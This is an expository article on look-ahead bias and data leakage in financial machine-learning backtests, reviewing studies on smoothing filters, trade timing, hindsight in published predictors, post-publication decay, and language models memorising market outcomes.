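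The scaling constants matter when a trading rule uses the scaled value directly. Suppose an analyst buys the index whenever its dividend yield is above average and otherwise holds cash. The S&P 500 yielded about 2.2% at the end of 1995, below its 1990–1995 average of about 3%, so the analyst would have held cash. But yields later fell so far that the average for 1990 to 2025 is only about 2%. In a backtest that uses this later average, the analyst would buy at the end of 1995, just before four years of large gains.

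To fill missing values, the analyst can carry forward the latest published figure or use the training median. Interpolation is wrong because it uses the next value as well as the last one. If a company's earnings are 100 in March and 130 in June, a straight line between them gives 110 in April, so the April row already contains information about the June increase.

Principal component analysis condenses many features into a few weighted sums that keep as much of their variation as possible. The analyst should estimate the weights on the training window and use the same weights for the test rows. When she re-estimates them each December, she should also recompute the components for all the training rows. Otherwise, a component's sign, which is arbitrary and can flip from one fit to the next, could reverse the feature's meaning between training and test.

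None of these steps uses the labels, which is the main reason they usually leak so little.

### Rolling windows and smoothing filters

A trailing five-day average for Wednesday covers that day and the four trading days before it, while a centred one covers Monday to Friday. Only the trailing average is correct for a feature, because the centred one includes data from after Wednesday. Centred averages are popular in charts because they line up with the data, and a single argument switches between the two in the Python library pandas.

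Misdating an estimation window by one row can create a result. Fu (2009) reported that stocks with high expected idiosyncratic volatility, the part of volatility that market-wide moves do not explain, earn higher returns. Park, Wei and Zhang, in *The Fu (2009) Positive Relation Between Idiosyncratic Volatility and Expected Returns*, could closely replicate this only when the volatility estimate for period $t$ used information from period $t$ itself. They found no significant relation when the estimate used only information up to $t-1$. A likely reason is that a large gain raises the estimated volatility for the same period, and individual stocks have more very large gains than equally large losses.

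Smoothing filters are riskier because their use of later data is harder to see. A wavelet filter splits a series into a smooth part and details at several time scales, shrinks the details to remove noise, and adds everything back together. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, starts with pairs of days. For closing prices $P_1$ and $P_2$, it separates their average from the difference between them and shrinks the difference. If the difference shrinks to zero, both days get the same smoothed price, $\tilde P = (P_1+P_2)/2$, and on the first day

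$$\tilde P - P_1 = \frac{P_2 - P_1}{2}$$

On the first day of each pair, the smoothed price minus the actual price is then half of the next day's price change, so a trader who buys when the smoothed price is higher and sells short when it is lower is always right. On the second day, the gap reflects only the change that has already happened, so the trader is right half the time if returns are unpredictable. Overall, the trader is right on 75% of days and, with normally distributed returns, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 7. Shrinking the difference only partway narrows the gap but doesn't change its sign, so the trades stay the same.

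To smooth correctly, the analyst runs the filter at each forecast origin on the prices up to that day and keeps only the last value. She has to do the same for the training rows. If she smooths the whole training window in one pass and only the test rows day by day, she doesn't inflate the test score, but she trains the model on features that partly contain their own labels. The model then tends to do badly in the test, where the features don't contain the labels.

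### Labels, index membership and revised figures

A label is an outcome, so it may use later data, but the analyst should not set its cut-offs with the full sample. For example, if she labels a month strong when its return is in the top third, she should calculate the cut-off from the training returns, even though the share of strong months in the test period may differ from a third.

Trimming extreme returns raises the same problem. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti re-examined trading factors in corporate bonds and report that many replicate only when researchers trim or cap returns realized after the portfolio-formation month, in some cases at thresholds computed from the full sample. Investors could not do this in practice because they don't know those returns when they form the portfolio.

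Some labels have no fixed horizon. *A Labeling Method for Financial Time Series Prediction Based on Trends* (2020) labels prices by the continuing trend they belong to. Nobody can tell that a trend has ended until prices have turned, so the analyst can use a row labeled this way for training only from that date. Purging should depend on the date of the turn rather than a set number of days.

A researcher needs the index membership list as it stood on each date, including companies that later went bankrupt, merged or dropped out, along with their final returns. Using today's list biases the sample toward companies that did well, as in Cheung's tests of TimesFM.

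Official statistics change after publication. The first estimate of US GDP for the last quarter of 2008, published in January 2009, showed a fall at an annual rate of 3.8%. Later revisions put the fall at more than 8%. If an analyst downloads the series today, her January 2009 row contains a figure that nobody had at the time. Point-in-time data include each version with its publication date, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs such an archive for US series. If she can only get the latest version, she can shift each figure to its publication date, which corrects the timing but leaves the revised values in the data.

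### The price at which a trade happens

A model that uses Monday's closing price cannot trade at Monday's opening price. The usual clean arrangement is to compute features after Monday's close, buy at Tuesday's open and measure the return from Tuesday's open. For a horizon of $h$ days and opening prices $O$, the label for day $t$ is then

$$y_t = \log\frac{O_{t+h+1}}{O_{t+1}}$$

The recorded price must also be one at which the strategy could have traded. Most stocks on China's main boards cannot move by more than 10% in a day. Once a stock reaches the upper limit, there may be no sellers, in which case a buyer could not have traded at the recorded close.

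Prices from different markets can also have different time stamps. *Better Opt Out* (Honarvar and Howard, 2025) re-examined signals that use option prices to forecast stock returns and found that they had look-ahead bias because the data record option and stock prices at different times. The paper also found that the signals predicted returns robustly from 1996 to 2008 and much less well afterwards.

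### Changing one rule at a time

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of five such errors by introducing each one separately. The study used daily prices and trading volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 US stocks from the S&P 500 and 186 Chinese stocks from the CSI 300, and tested on each year from 2016 to 2024 with models trained on earlier data. Every day, a model scored all the stocks and the strategy held the top tenth in equal amounts, with trading costs of 0.05% of the value traded.

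The six models were a fixed momentum rule that ranks stocks by their past 20-day return, ridge regression, boosted trees, a small neural network that also sees averages over each stock's most correlated peers, an LSTM, and a transformer, a neural network that weighs different past days against each other. They forecast returns over five and 20 days. The clean version used the arrangement above, with a purchase at the next day's open. The five errors were:

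- **Centred windows.** Rolling statistics for a day include data up to three days later.
- **Same-day open.** The features include the day's high, low, close and volume, but the strategy buys at that day's open.
- **Full-sample scaling.** The averages and standard deviations come from all years.
- **Two-sided graph.** The correlations that identify a stock's peers come from 126 trading days on each side of the start of the month.
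- **Same-day close.** The features include the closing price, and the strategy buys at that price.

Everything else stayed the same, including the model settings. The table gives the clean Sharpe ratio for US stocks at the five-day horizon and how much each error added to it.

| Model | Clean | Centred windows | Same-day open | Full-sample scaling | Two-sided graph | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
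| Momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Peer network | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The Sharpe ratio of 20 is unrealistically high because Zhang and colleagues deliberately built these versions to be impossible to trade. They describe them as "infeasible, oracle-like protocols". With the same-day open, the strategy buys in the morning using that evening's prices, so it can pick the stocks that are about to rise.

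A rough calculation shows how centred windows produce results of the same size. Suppose a feature is a stock's average return over five days, shifted three days into the future. That average includes the open-to-open return the strategy earns, so if daily returns are independent, the two have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The top tenth of stocks by this feature score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If each stock's own daily volatility is 1.5%, the portfolio beats the average stock by $0.45 \times 1.75 \times 1.5\%$, or 1.2% a day. With 44 stocks, most of their individual noise averages out, leaving mainly market risk of about 1% a day. The annual Sharpe ratio is about 18.

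These figures are not estimates of how much the results of a typical published study are inflated. A researcher who saw a Sharpe ratio of 20 would look for a bug, but an accidental leak in one minor feature might add 0.5 to the ratio and go unnoticed.

The pattern was much the same elsewhere. For Chinese stocks at the five-day horizon, the clean ridge regression had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84. Centred windows added 21.70 to it, and the same-day open added 26.16. Across the four nonlinear models and both horizons, each of these two errors added about 12 on average in the US and 16 in China, while the other three errors each added 0.11 or less. For ridge regression, both large errors raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years in both markets. Costs of 0.50% per trade lowered the clean Sharpe ratios to −2.43 in the US and −3.91 in China, but every ratio with either of the two large errors stayed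 above 14.

Zhang and colleagues checked that the gains came from the information they meant to leak. For the same-day open, they replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. Ridge regression's 2024 Sharpe ratio fell by 35.35 in the US and 20.43 in China, while the clean version's ratio barely changed. They ran a similar check on centred windows by altering later data.

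Momentum isolates the effect of the trade price because its score uses no centred statistics. The score covers 20 days, including today, so trading at today's open lets the strategy profit from a move that its score already includes.

The 0.00 gain from full-sample scaling with ridge regression is almost guaranteed by the algebra, because the penalty is tiny relative to hundreds of thousands of rows and the coefficients absorb any change in the scaling constants. It is little evidence that the error is harmless for a strategy that buys when a scaled valuation ratio is above zero. The transformer's gain of 0.38 may be noise, since at 20 days the same error added 0.11 in the US and subtracted 0.06 in China.

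The benchmark trained the LSTM and the transformer for only one pass through a sample of 12,000 rows, so their gains may be smaller only because they had not learned to use the leak. At least 422 of the 439 US stocks traded on every day of the 15 years, which suggests that most failed companies are missing. This could raise the clean Sharpe ratios, although it affects the differences between the leaky and clean results less. The strategy also takes only long positions, so a rising market may explain much of the clean Sharpe ratio of 0.68.

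### A synthetic market with planted errors

*The Illusion of Alpha*, a 2026 preprint by Kavya Bhand and Aadi Joshi, measures leakage in a simulated market. The market has 30 stocks over ten years, with mean-reverting prices, sudden jumps, delistings and changing membership. Bhand and Joshi use logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees (XGBoost) to select stocks to buy and to sell short. They also run an external check on 49 real US industry portfolios.

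| Error | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, leaky |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling scaling that reaches 16 days ahead, three models | 0.15 to 0.57 | 1.15 to 2.84 |
| Random k-fold, XGBoost | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Leaky retraining, XGBoost | 0.57 | 1.76 |

The 16-day error works like the centred window. Rolling scaling subtracts a recent average from the current value. If that average includes the next 16 days, a stock with a low scaled price is usually about to rise. XGBoost's results were inflated the most. The Sharpe ratios are far below 20 even though this window reaches further ahead, probably because a portfolio of 30 stocks is noisier than one of 439 and because each day's return is a smaller part of a longer window.

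XGBoost's clean Sharpe ratio is 0.17 in one comparison and 0.57 in another. A Sharpe ratio estimated from ten years of returns has a standard error of at least 0.32, so a difference of 0.4 between two clean designs could easily be chance. The gaps of 1.2 and 1.6 between clean and leaky versions are much harder to explain by chance, and the inflation in the Sharpe ratio was stable across sub-periods.

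Scaling the data and computing principal components on the full sample caused only minor distortions, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result for scaling. Using only surviving companies, or ranking stocks with future data, had smaller effects than the errors in the table but still produced misleading results, especially in the nonlinear models.

Neither study tests the error of choosing features by their full-sample relation to returns, and Zhang and colleagues also keep the model settings fixed in every version. The rankings of dangerous errors therefore leave out full-sample selection, and a low rank for scaling or principal components does not show that selection is harmless.

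### Wavelet smoothing in PLOS ONE

Two papers in the journal PLOS ONE reported very high profits from neural networks fed with wavelet-smoothed prices. *Forecasting East Asian Indices Futures via a Novel Hybrid of Wavelet-PCA Denoising* (Chan Phooi M’ng and Mehralizadeh, 2016) reported an average return of 34.7% a year on Hang Seng futures from 2005 to 2014, compared with 8.5% for holding the futures. *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders* (Bao, Yue and Rao, 2017) tested a similar approach on six stock indices. According to the critic Zachary David, it claimed average returns of about 46% a year for the S&P 500 and 59% for the Nikkei.

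In *Accountability, Generalizability, and Rigor in Finance Research*, David argued that Bao and colleagues first smoothed the entire price series, so that every smoothed price depended on later ones. Bao and colleagues describe smoothing with the Haar wavelet as the first of their three stages. Their strategy buys when the forecast is above the current actual price. If "actual" means the unsmoothed close, a network that repeated its latest smoothed input as its forecast would trade on exactly the gap in the Haar example. But David also complained that Bao and colleagues' paper leaves "actual" unclear, and neither team published code, so outsiders can't establish what either program did.

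HackerNoon's *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help improve a Long Short Term Memory predictor* found another leak in a program that implements this approach. The program uses the entire series to compute the threshold for shrinking the wavelet details. This is probably a smaller problem than the smoothing itself, which puts the next day's price into each row, because the threshold is a single constant, like an average used for scaling.

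The evidence that the 2016 paper's data preparation used later observations is weaker. Chan Phooi M'ng and Mehralizadeh write that they added one day's data at a time, repeated the smoothing and then forecast the next day, which is the correct order. They also filled holidays with the average of the previous five days, which uses no later data. David suspected other errors, mainly that the inputs to the forecast of a day's close included technical indicators computed from that same close.

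Even if the smoothing used no later observations, the 2016 paper has another problem. The researchers tried 2,576 combinations of wavelet, smoothing level, threshold and number of components, and reported results for the best ones over the same ten years used to choose them. If all the combinations were worthless and independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, or 28% a year at a volatility of 25%. Many of them are near-copies, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the reported profit.

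The reported accuracy is also inconsistent with the profits. The Hang Seng forecasts missed by 4.07% on average, while forecasting no change would have missed by about 1% on a typical day. The unsmoothed network used for comparison missed by 579%, so beating it is weak evidence of accuracy.

David reported in 2018 that PLOS ONE had opened investigations into both papers. One team had admitted an error in its manuscript but denied any in its code. The copies in the US National Library of Medicine's archive carry no correction or retraction notice. Nobody can tell how much of the profit came from smoothing without the code or a corrected rerun. David (2019), in *Information leakage in financial machine learning research*, wrote that progress in applying machine learning to finance had mostly stagnated and that similar, routine mistakes were still appearing.

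Researchers still use the method. *Enhancing Deep Learning Forecasts with Wavelet Decomposition*, published in 2026, reports that wavelets consistently but modestly reduced the errors of three kinds of neural network in forecasting Ghana's stock index. To judge any such result, a reader needs to know whether the authors reran the filter at every forecast date.

### Option returns that vanished

*Too Good to Be True*, by Duarte, Jones and colleagues, re-examines published option-trading strategies with remarkably high returns. LeCompte's *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests* gives average monthly returns before trading costs from the October 2023 draft, both for the strategies as published and for versions that use only information available before the trade.

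| Strategy | Period | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options chosen by the company's profitability | January 2012 to June 2020 | 2.27% | 0.10% |
| Liquidity provision, call options | January 1996 to April 2016 | 1.52% | 0.19% |

The corrections removed 96% and 88% of the average returns. The researchers who made the corrections had first replicated the published strategies, so these reductions are better evidence of the size of the bias than a comparison of two papers with separate data sets.

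*When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price*, an article from Duarte's own school, Rice Business, describes how the error arose in an influential study that reported average returns of more than 3% a day, which would multiply an investor's money by about 1,700 if reinvested for a year. The study filtered for options that were easy to trade, which is a normal way to clean option data. But it applied the filters at the start of the day using each option's average price over the whole day.

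An option whose price rises during the day has a higher average price for that day. A filter that depends on the average can therefore favour options that are about to gain, even if the researcher intended only to drop unreliable prices. When Duarte and colleagues used only information traders had at the start of the day, they found much smaller returns and higher risk.

Duarte and colleagues had to try 190 procedures to reproduce the sample in one study, because the paper did not describe its selection clearly enough. They examined only three papers, all of which had attracted attention for their extraordinary returns, so their results can't show how common the error is among option studies. Duarte believes there may be more cases. The school's article gives Duarte's account but no response from the researchers who wrote the original papers.

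### Pockets of Predictability

In *Pockets of Predictability* (Journal of Finance, 2023), Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argued that stock returns are unpredictable most of the time, but that simple predictors work for short periods, which investors can identify as they happen. Their daily data run from 1926 to 2016, and the predictors are the dividend-price ratio, the three-month interest rate, the gap between long and short rates, and recent volatility.

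The method first regresses returns on a predictor, giving more weight to recent days. If $u$ is a past day's distance from the forecast date, as a fraction of a 2.5-year window, the weight is proportional to

$$K(u) = \tfrac{3}{2}(1-u^2), \quad -1 < u < 0$$

The condition $u < 0$ makes this a forecast because it gives every later day a weight of zero. The next step compares the model's squared errors with those of the past average return and smooths the difference over the previous year. When the model has been doing better for at least 21 trading days, the market is in a "pocket" and the investor uses the model's forecast. Using later data in either step could make a lucky stretch look like a pocket that an investor could have recognised in time.

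In 2024, Cakici and co-authors reported look-ahead bias caused by an error in the original code. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann answered with a revised method the same year. It regresses realised returns on the model's own forecasts over the past year, limits the slope $\hat\lambda$ to between 0 and 1, and shrinks it toward a target $\lambda_0$:

$$\hat\lambda^{G} = \lambda_0 + \frac{1}{1+g}\left(\hat\lambda - \lambda_0\right)$$

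With their settings of $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $g = 2$, this keeps a third of the slope, so a forecast of 0.3% shrinks to at most 0.1%. They also capped extreme forecasts and dropped a time trend from the step that identifies pockets.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then tested how much the revised result depends on such choices. Using the data and code from the original replication package, they varied nine of them and ran all 19,440 combinations. The table shows how single changes affect the alpha (the return that market exposure doesn't explain) of one strategy that averages forecasts across predictors.

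| Version of the revised method | Annual alpha |
|---|---|
| As revised in 2024 | 4.51% |
| With the time trend from 2023 | 1.65% |
| Shrinking toward the past average return instead of zero | 1.05% |
| Without capping extreme forecasts | About half of the original |

These figures show that the revised result depends heavily on small choices, including some on which the 2023 and 2024 versions differ, but they do not measure the coding error. Restoring the time trend, which Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann considered unimportant, removes more than half of the alpha. Most of the 19,440 versions failed to reproduce the strong performance reported in 2024, and most did not beat the past average return at the 5% significance level.

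The profits also depended on the period and trading costs. Before 1990, most of the models forecast significantly better than the past average. From 1990 to 2016, their test statistics were about half as large and typically not significant. With costs of 0.10%, no strategy had a significant alpha in those later years, and at 0.05% none had a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the market.

Cakici and colleagues regard the coding error as potentially correctable and the sensitivity to design as the deeper problem. Correcting the code can keep later returns out of each forecast, but the 2024 settings still wouldn't be independent of the history that ended in 2016, because researchers had already studied that history when they chose the settings.

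## Predictors chosen with hindsight before any split

The analyst's program now repeats every choice it makes inside each training window, but she gave it the list of 100 candidate predictors. If she compiled that list in 2025 from predictors that researchers had found to work, the list depends partly on returns from her test years. Nested cross-validation can't repeat that selection because it happened in published research, outside her program.

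As a worst case, suppose researchers test 1,000 worthless, independent stock-picking signals on data from 1963 to 2019, and journals publish those with a t-statistic above 2 in either direction. About 45 signals pass by luck, with an average t-statistic of 2.37, which over 57 years is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.31 each. An analyst trains on 1963 to 1986, tests on 1987 to 2019, and lets her program set each signal's direction from the training data alone. The luck is spread over all 57 years, so the training data usually show the direction that was profitable over the full period, and an equally weighted combination of the 45 signals has a test Sharpe ratio of about 2. Checking her code would not reveal the mistake, because the signals were selected before she split the data. Stricter thresholds such as Novy-Marx's would help only if she knew how many signals the researchers had tried.

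Some published predictors have predictive power, so the real effect must be smaller. One way to measure it is to replace the published list with predictors that nobody chose for their performance.

### More than 18,000 mechanical signals

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, did this for US stocks. They applied 76 transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 items from company accounts. After dropping meaningless and redundant combinations, they had 18,113 signals. They followed a method from a 2017 study by two of them, Yan and Zheng.

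The data covered 15,035 stocks from July 1963 to June 2019, excluding financial companies and shares priced below $1. To avoid using accounts before investors had them, Li and colleagues paired each year's accounts with returns starting the following July. They trained boosted trees to forecast each stock's return over the next year. For the first forecast, they trained on 1963 to 1974, compared 15 combinations of two settings on 1975 to 1986, and refitted the model on both periods using the best combination. They repeated this every year through 2019. The strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts, sold short the tenth with the lowest, and held both for a year.

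This test is properly nested by the standards of the previous sections. The Sharpe ratio was 1.02 with stocks weighted equally and 0.30 with stocks weighted by market value. Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who used published predictors, had reported 1.73 and 0.81 for boosted trees. To check whether their code caused the lower ratios, Li and colleagues ran it on two sets of published predictors. Every row of the table except the one for Gu, Kelly and Xiu covers test years from 1987 to 2019, and ranges cover neural networks with one to five hidden layers.

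| Signals and method | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, value weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18,113 mechanical signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 18,113 mechanical signals, neural networks | 0.74 to 1.16 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu, boosted trees (1987–2016) | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 94 published predictors, boosted trees | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| 94 published predictors, neural networks | 2.21 to 2.81 | 0.88 to 1.25 |
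| 207 published predictors, boosted trees | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| 207 published predictors, neural networks | 3.29 to 3.57 | 1.29 to 1.75 |

With equal weights, the same code produced Sharpe ratios two to three and a half times as high when it used published predictors, so weak code cannot explain the gap. The value-weighted evidence is less clear. A Sharpe ratio measured over about 33 years has a standard error of about 0.18, so if the strategies' returns are uncorrelated, the difference between 0.30 and 0.72 is only about 1.7 times its own standard error.

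The two tests also differ in more than their lists of predictors. With the mechanical signals, the trees forecast yearly returns and the strategy traded once a year, but with the published predictors, the models forecast monthly returns. The mechanical signals come only from company accounts, while published lists include signals based on prices, some of which fade within weeks. Running the published predictors at a yearly horizon would have shown how much of the gap comes from the horizon.

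A separate experiment with price signals avoids the difference in horizon. Li and colleagues gave the trees each stock's monthly returns over the past ten years, except the latest month, and forecast one month ahead. The Sharpe ratios were 1.04 with equal weights and 0.46 with value weights. Adding just one signal, the latest month's return, raised them to 1.77 and 0.66. Other researchers who used only the past 24 months reported 2.96 with equal weights, and others who used the past 12 reported 0.78 with value weights, though for different periods.

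Li and colleagues argue that an investor could plausibly have chosen these shorter histories at the time. They are right, but the choice looks more natural now than it did in 1987, because the best-known study of momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, did not appear until 1993.

In data to 2017, the strategy based on accounts still earned 0.73% a month after trading costs with equal weights and 0.25% with value weights. The strategy based on past returns lost money after costs under both weightings because it turned over more than its whole portfolio every month.

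### Ranking signals by past performance only

Li and colleagues showed that the mechanical signals contained more information than the trees extracted, using a simple rule they call recursive ranking. They built a long-short portfolio from each of the 18,113 signals. Every year, they ranked the signals by the t-statistic of their portfolios' alphas, using only data up to that point. They then bought the portfolios of the top tenth of signals, sold short those of the bottom tenth, and held them for a year.

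This method selects features inside the training window, as in step 4 of the nested algorithm, but fits no model afterwards. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights, both well above the trees' results on the same signals.

The timing of the ranking is essential because ranking over all 33 test years at once would be full-sample selection. Even with 100 worthless signals, buying the top ten and selling short the bottom ten would then give an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.35, not far from what Li and colleagues earned without hindsight.

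With equal weights, recursive ranking earned slightly less than the trees, 0.87% a month compared with 0.95%. Its Sharpe ratio was higher because its returns were steadier, with a monthly standard deviation of about 1.9% compared with 3.3%. Each tenth contains about 1,800 signals, so much of the improvement probably comes from averaging many weak signals rather than identifying a few strong ones. With value weights, recursive ranking also doubled the return, from 0.40% to 0.80% a month.

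The choice of ranking rule involved some hindsight. Li and colleagues added the rule at a referee's suggestion because Yan and Zheng had already reported large gains from a similar one. Yan and Zheng published in 2017, so they must have used returns from earlier years, which make up most of the 1987–2019 test period. Each year's ranking is free of leakage, but the decision to try ranking was not independent of the test years. The choice of boosted-tree software, which dates from 2017, has the same problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may have lacked the necessary computing power and algorithms.

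*Replication Study on "Machine Learning from a 'Universe' of Signals"* used 78 features instead of the original 18,113, and data from 1969 to 2018. It reports a lower Sharpe ratio than the original and an insignificant alpha, and attributes the difference mainly to having fewer features and a different period. The researchers say they confirmed that feature engineering matters more than model complexity. But they did not rebuild the large set of signals, so they could not test whether a mechanical list does worse than a published one.

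### Admitting predictors only after publication

A second approach uses published predictors, but each one only after its publication. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov did this with 320 published predictors of US stock returns in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*. Their model for 2005 could use only the 137 predictors published by 2004, and the full list was available from 2016. They trained on data from 1957 onward, with a six-year validation period before each test year, and retrained every year.

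They started from a typical backtest, with all 320 predictors and test years from 2000 to 2021, then added three restrictions in turn. The table shows average monthly value-weighted returns for five of their ten rows.

| Model | All predictors, from 2000 | Published predictors only | Also only from 2005 | Also after trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.30% | 0.80% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
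| Neural network, two layers | 1.90% | 0.69% | 0.41% | 0.16% |
| Neural network, five layers | 2.14% | 1.49% | 1.17% | 0.90% |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.80% | 1.94% | 1.60% | 1.39% |
| Average of all nine strategies | 1.80% | 1.34% | 1.00% | 0.77% |

Azevedo and colleagues report that the publication rule lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 26% on average, the later start by 11% and trading costs by 15%. They put the total reduction in performance at about 57%, which matches the fall in average monthly return from 1.80% to 0.77%. In their conclusion they call the later start the largest of the three effects, but their introduction and the table show that the publication rule had a larger effect.

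The 26% is the most direct estimate of what hindsight adds to this kind of test, but it mixes two effects. In 2005, the publication rule removed knowledge that investors did not have, and it also cut the number of predictors from 320 to 137. A model using 137 predictors chosen at random from the 320 would probably also have done worse than one using them all. Comparing the published 137 with random sets of 137 would separate the effects.

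The rule may also be too strict. Some investors probably knew about certain predictors before academics published them, so a test that uses predictors only after publication can understate what those investors could have earned.

The results also vary widely between models. Removing unpublished predictors cut the two-layer network's return by almost two-thirds but slightly raised the one-layer LSTM's. The standard error of the LSTM's monthly return is about 0.4 percentage points, so the gain could easily be chance and does not show that the LSTM was unaffected by hindsight.

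Azevedo and colleagues emphasise this LSTM, which had the highest Sharpe ratio after costs, 0.84, compared with an average of about 0.53 for the nine strategies. Picking the strategy with the best test score is another round of selection. If all nine were equally good and their returns had a correlation of 0.5, the highest of their Sharpe ratios over 17 years would still exceed its true value by about 0.25.

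### How returns decay after publication

Even a real predictor can become less profitable once investors know about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors beyond the data used in the original studies. Returns were 26% lower than in the original samples during the years between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

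They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, meaning luck in the original sample, because some investors may already have been trading on early versions of the research. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from its publication. The decline was larger for predictors with higher original returns, which fits both explanations. Predictors also kept higher returns in stocks that are risky and hard to trade, which is expected if trading costs deter the investors who would otherwise remove the profit.

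Suppose a study with data ending in 2000 finds that a predictor earns 1% a month, and a journal publishes it at the end of 2005. If its return falls by the average amounts, the predictor earns 0.74% a month from 2001 to 2005 and 0.42% from 2006. A backtest from 1987 to 2019 would cover 14 years at 1%, five at 0.74% and 14 at 0.42%, for an average of 0.71%. This overstates the predictor's current return by 70%, even if the predictor is genuine and the backtest has no coding errors.

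### Hindsight, economic reasoning or noise

Luck in the published predictors is the easiest to bound of several possible explanations for the gap between published and mechanical signals. Li and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and Zimmermann that publication bias accounts for only around 12% of published returns. Cutting the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.35 by 12% leaves about 2.07, and cutting it by McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26% leaves 1.74. Both are far above the 1.02 that the trees achieved with mechanical signals. The cut could be larger for a machine-learning strategy than for the average predictor, because the model favours predictors with the best past returns, and their returns declined most.

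But the 12% estimate covers luck, not hindsight. An investor in 1987 did not know which real predictors researchers would later discover, so using them in a 1987 test overstates what she could have earned, even if none of their returns came from luck. Luck inflates forecasts of future returns because it will not recur. Knowing the real predictors too early inflates the account of what past investors could have earned, but the analyst can still use those predictors today, at whatever profit remains after others trade on them.

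Curated lists may also contain sound economic reasoning that an investor could have applied at the time. Li and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that human choices about the inputs help the model to learn. The results of Azevedo and colleagues give it some support, since their models kept about three-quarters of their average return with only predictors that were already public. But Li and colleagues cannot separate good reasoning from hindsight in their own comparison, because a published list does not show whether somebody chose a predictor for a good reason or found it by searching the data.

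The learner also accounts for part of the gap. Recursive ranking, the simpler method, did much better than boosted trees on the same mechanical signals, so the trees must have been overwhelmed by noise or poorly suited to so many inputs. With value weights, ranking's 1.17 falls within the 0.72 to 1.25 range for models using the 94 published predictors, so the value-weighted gap could come mostly from the learner. With equal weights, which give small stocks more influence, ranking's 1.60 is still well below the 2.21 to 3.64 for published predictors.

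Trading on published predictors lowers their later returns, so the gap would probably have been larger without such trading.

Together, these results suggest that hindsight adds roughly a quarter to a third to the measured return of a strategy built on published predictors. A 26% cut means that the original figure was about 35% higher than the corrected one. This estimate comes from one study of US stocks and includes the effect of having fewer inputs. The analyst's simplest correction is to record when each of her 100 predictors became public and let the program use it only from that date. This keeps luck from the years before publication out of the test, though that luck still makes the predictor look good in training.

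### Pretrained models trained on the test years

A pretrained model can bring the same hindsight into a single feature. Suppose the analyst asks a language model to rate each month's financial news as good or bad for stocks, and adds the rating to her features. For March 2009, the model reads only that month's news. But if its training data run to 2023, they include many articles about the rally that began that month, and those articles influenced the weights that produce the rating. Nested cross-validation would not remove this hindsight, because every training window uses the same pretrained model.

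Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for memorised outcomes. They give a language model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They do not use the answer itself but the probabilities that the model assigns to the three options:

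$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

Lookahead propensity (LAP) is near one when the model predicts a direction and near zero when it outputs "unknown". Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose about 318% after news of a government loan. The average LAP was clearly positive for years covered by the model's training data and fell almost to zero in 2024, the first year after that data ended.

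To find out whether this memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the same model judge whether headlines were good or bad for a stock, and regressed the next day's return on that judgement. In simplified form, their regression is

$$r_{i,t+1} = a + b\,s_{i,t} + c\,\text{LAP}_{i,t+1} + d\,(s_{i,t} \times \text{LAP}_{i,t+1}) + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

where $s$ is the model's judgement of the headline for company $i$ on day $t$. A positive $d$ means that the judgement predicts returns better when the model is more likely to have memorised the outcome. On average, a one-step improvement in the judgement predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Raising LAP by one standard deviation increased that effect by 0.067 points, or about a third. The interaction was also positive in a second application, which used earnings calls to forecast company investment, but the evidence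 was weaker, with a t-statistic of 2.01.

The most convincing result comes from the date-only question, which contains no headlines or other news. The difference between $P_{\text{up}}$ and $P_{\text{down}}$ for this question predicted returns on its own, with a t-statistic of 3.53, but only where LAP was high. This predictive power must therefore come from the training data.

The interaction is harder to interpret. Companies and dates with a high LAP probably received more press coverage, and headlines may matter more for returns on such days even without memorisation. Gao and colleagues point out that the interaction disappears after the training data end. But LAP is almost zero everywhere in that period, which leaves little variation for estimating an interaction, so its disappearance is weak evidence. The test also needs access to the model's answer probabilities.

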